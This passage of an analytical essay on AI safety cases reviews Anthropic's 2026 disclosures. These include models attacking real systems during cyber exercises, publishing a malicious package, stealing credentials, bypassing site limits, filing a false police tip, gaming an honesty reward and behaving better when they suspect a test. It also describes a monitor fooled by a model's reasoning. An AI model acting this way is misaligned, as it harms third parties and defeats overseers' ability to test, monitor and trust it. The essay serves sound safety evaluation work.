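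They also find faults in how researchers build the arguments. For instance, the UK institute's cyberattack template goes from test evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of a new kind of attack, without any reasoning to connect them. They note that some AI researchers recommend writing a risk case alongside a safety case, although risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and the Ministry of Defence has since rejected the idea.

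The record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation is a reason to trust an AI safety case only if AI developers adopt the methods used in those industries. Feakins and colleagues warn that without those methods, the result could be "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company had already decided.

The criticism fits the early proposals better than current practice. OpenAI's guidelines now call for a case before training continues, and Anthropic's 2026 reports discuss what its training rewards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic gives more of the kind of history that Feakins and colleagues want:

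- In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty.
- In April it stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks as faulty.
- It discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning.

The accidental training is particularly worrying because METR's questions had exposed a similar problem during the pilot. Anthropic then tried to avoid it but still let it happen again. A safety case that covered only tests of the finished model could easily miss such a mistake.

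A history of careful decisions is weaker evidence about an AI model than about an engine. An engineer can usually calculate how a thicker engine blade will behave. By contrast, when Anthropic looked back through Mythos 5's training for the cause of some dangerous behaviour, it couldn't identify a single cause.

### When the model recognises the test

Tests at the end of development are even less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Opus 4 rarely wrote that it suspected a test, but by February 2026 such suspicion had a "moderate effect" on Opus 4.6, according to an Anthropic finding quoted by Upstox. The model generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected that someone was watching. Anthropic didn't think this hid important problems, because it had improved its tests and could also examine the model's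 internal activity and its behaviour in real use.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of situations that it thinks are real and 0.1 per cent of those that it thinks are tests. If it recognises 5 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 0.1% ≈ 1.9%.

If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, they will measure:

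0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%.

The model behaves equally badly in real use in both cases, but it looks about ten times safer in the second. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because it only measures the wrong number more precisely.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it thinks its actions have no real consequences. After its models had broken into real systems, Anthropic built a simulated version of one of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that the situation was simulated, so it's hard to know whether the 30 per cent reflects how reckless they are or how well they recognise a simulation.

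Asking a model whether its actions did harm doesn't give a conclusive answer. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

### What happened in July

The incidents are the best test so far of Anthropic's arguments. In each of the three exercises that Anthropic disclosed in July, a model was supposed to break into an imaginary organisation and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they couldn't reach the real internet, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what they did when they reached it.

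In one exercise, the imaginary company had the same name as a real website. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued the attack.

The AI model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. It noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Within about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's systems.

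The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It argued that the models had relied on false information and that the newest one had stopped by itself, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

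By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 episode from various points and added clues that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. When the researchers reran the third incident, the research model usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

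Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The admission is serious because much of Anthropic's safety argument depends on models' written reasoning. The July explanation had also treated one good outcome as a sign of safety, as the ministry did with the Nimrod's flying record.

### What Anthropic found in October

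On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, from ordinary tests and internal work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some involved federal, state and local government sites, and that Anthropic thought the practical effects were minimal.

In one case, Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool. It found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another, on 18 July, the smaller Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, a delay the police called unacceptable.

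Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins. In most of them, though, a model that couldn't finish its task worked around the obstacle. This does little damage when the obstacle is a website's fee, but it would matter much more if the obstacle were Anthropic's own monitoring. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new blocking tools stopped every known case when it tried them. Anthropic also accepted that training models to behave better may not be enough.

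### Was "very low" wrong?

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' own actions "very low" in October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. None of the incidents it disclosed afterwards came close to a catastrophe, so they don't strictly contradict the ratings.

Hardly anything short of a catastrophe could show that a safety case's low risk rating was wrong. We would expect a year without disaster whether the yearly risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. It's more useful to check the claims that supported the rating.

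| What Anthropic relied on | What the incidents showed | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no lasting, hidden goals | The models kept to their assigned tasks and didn't hide what they did | Well |
| Audits before release find serious bad tendencies | The audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe | Badly |
| Written reasoning shows what a model is doing | Mythos 5 insisted it was in a simulation, but clues to the contrary barely changed its actions | Badly in this case |
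| Monitors catch harmful actions | New live monitors reliably catch them in replays; a monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed Mythos 5 | Partly |
| Staff find out in time to respond | A break-in from January went unnoticed until August | Badly, at least for tests |

The monitor missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the situation was a simulation. The model and the safeguard therefore failed because of the same mistake.

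Anthropic and its reviewers had named some of these gaps in advance. METR had warned about models recognising tests and about the company's weak efforts to collect incidents. Anthropic had reported milder versions of the same behaviour, such as Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. But Anthropic had not expected the tests themselves to cause harm. Its security work that spring had focused on its own systems, and it says it missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

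The "very low" rating may have been correct, but Anthropic had less reason to be confident in it than readers would have thought. The clearest example is the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened before Anthropic published its risk report on that model, but the report's writers didn't know about it, so they were missing one of the most important facts about the model. Raising the rating to "low" in August was a reasonable response.

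### How to recognise a weak report

A report that admits many problems can look worse than one that admits none, so counting the admissions is a poor way to judge it. Haddon-Cave's list of faults, Tim Kelly's list of common traps and Anthropic's recent experience suggest better signs of weakness:

- The report doesn't explain what happened to each hazard it lists. Readers of the Nimrod case needed to know that 40 per cent were still open, and who would deal with them.
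- It treats a clean record as evidence without describing how hard anyone looked for trouble.
- It describes a safeguard without saying where the safeguard operates. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that its filters against biological weapons hadn't covered its human feedback platforms for 11 months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. About 50,000 people had used those platforms.
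- It doesn't name any result that would have changed the conclusion.
- The people who run the system didn't help to write it. For an AI developer, these include the engineers who build the training tasks and the staff who answer the monitors' alerts.
- The outside reviewer doesn't list what they read and how they tried to break the argument.
- It gives trivial dangers as much space as the one that could kill people. Haddon-Cave thought some military safety cases were long mainly to justify the consultants' invoices.
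- It keeps explaining why a fault doesn't matter. Tim Kelly called this an "apologetic safety case", written so that nobody has to face an expensive redesign.

Readers shouldn't dismiss a report for showing one or two of these signs, particularly if it is a trial version. Anthropic's pilot, for example, gave no numerical estimate but listed developments that would make the company reconsider.

Readers can learn more by checking whether and how the company revises its argument after something goes wrong. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases sat on shelves once they were written. Anthropic withdrew its reassuring explanation of the July incidents within six weeks and published the evidence against it. Its next Risk Report should show which claims about audits, written reasoning and monitoring the company has changed as a result.
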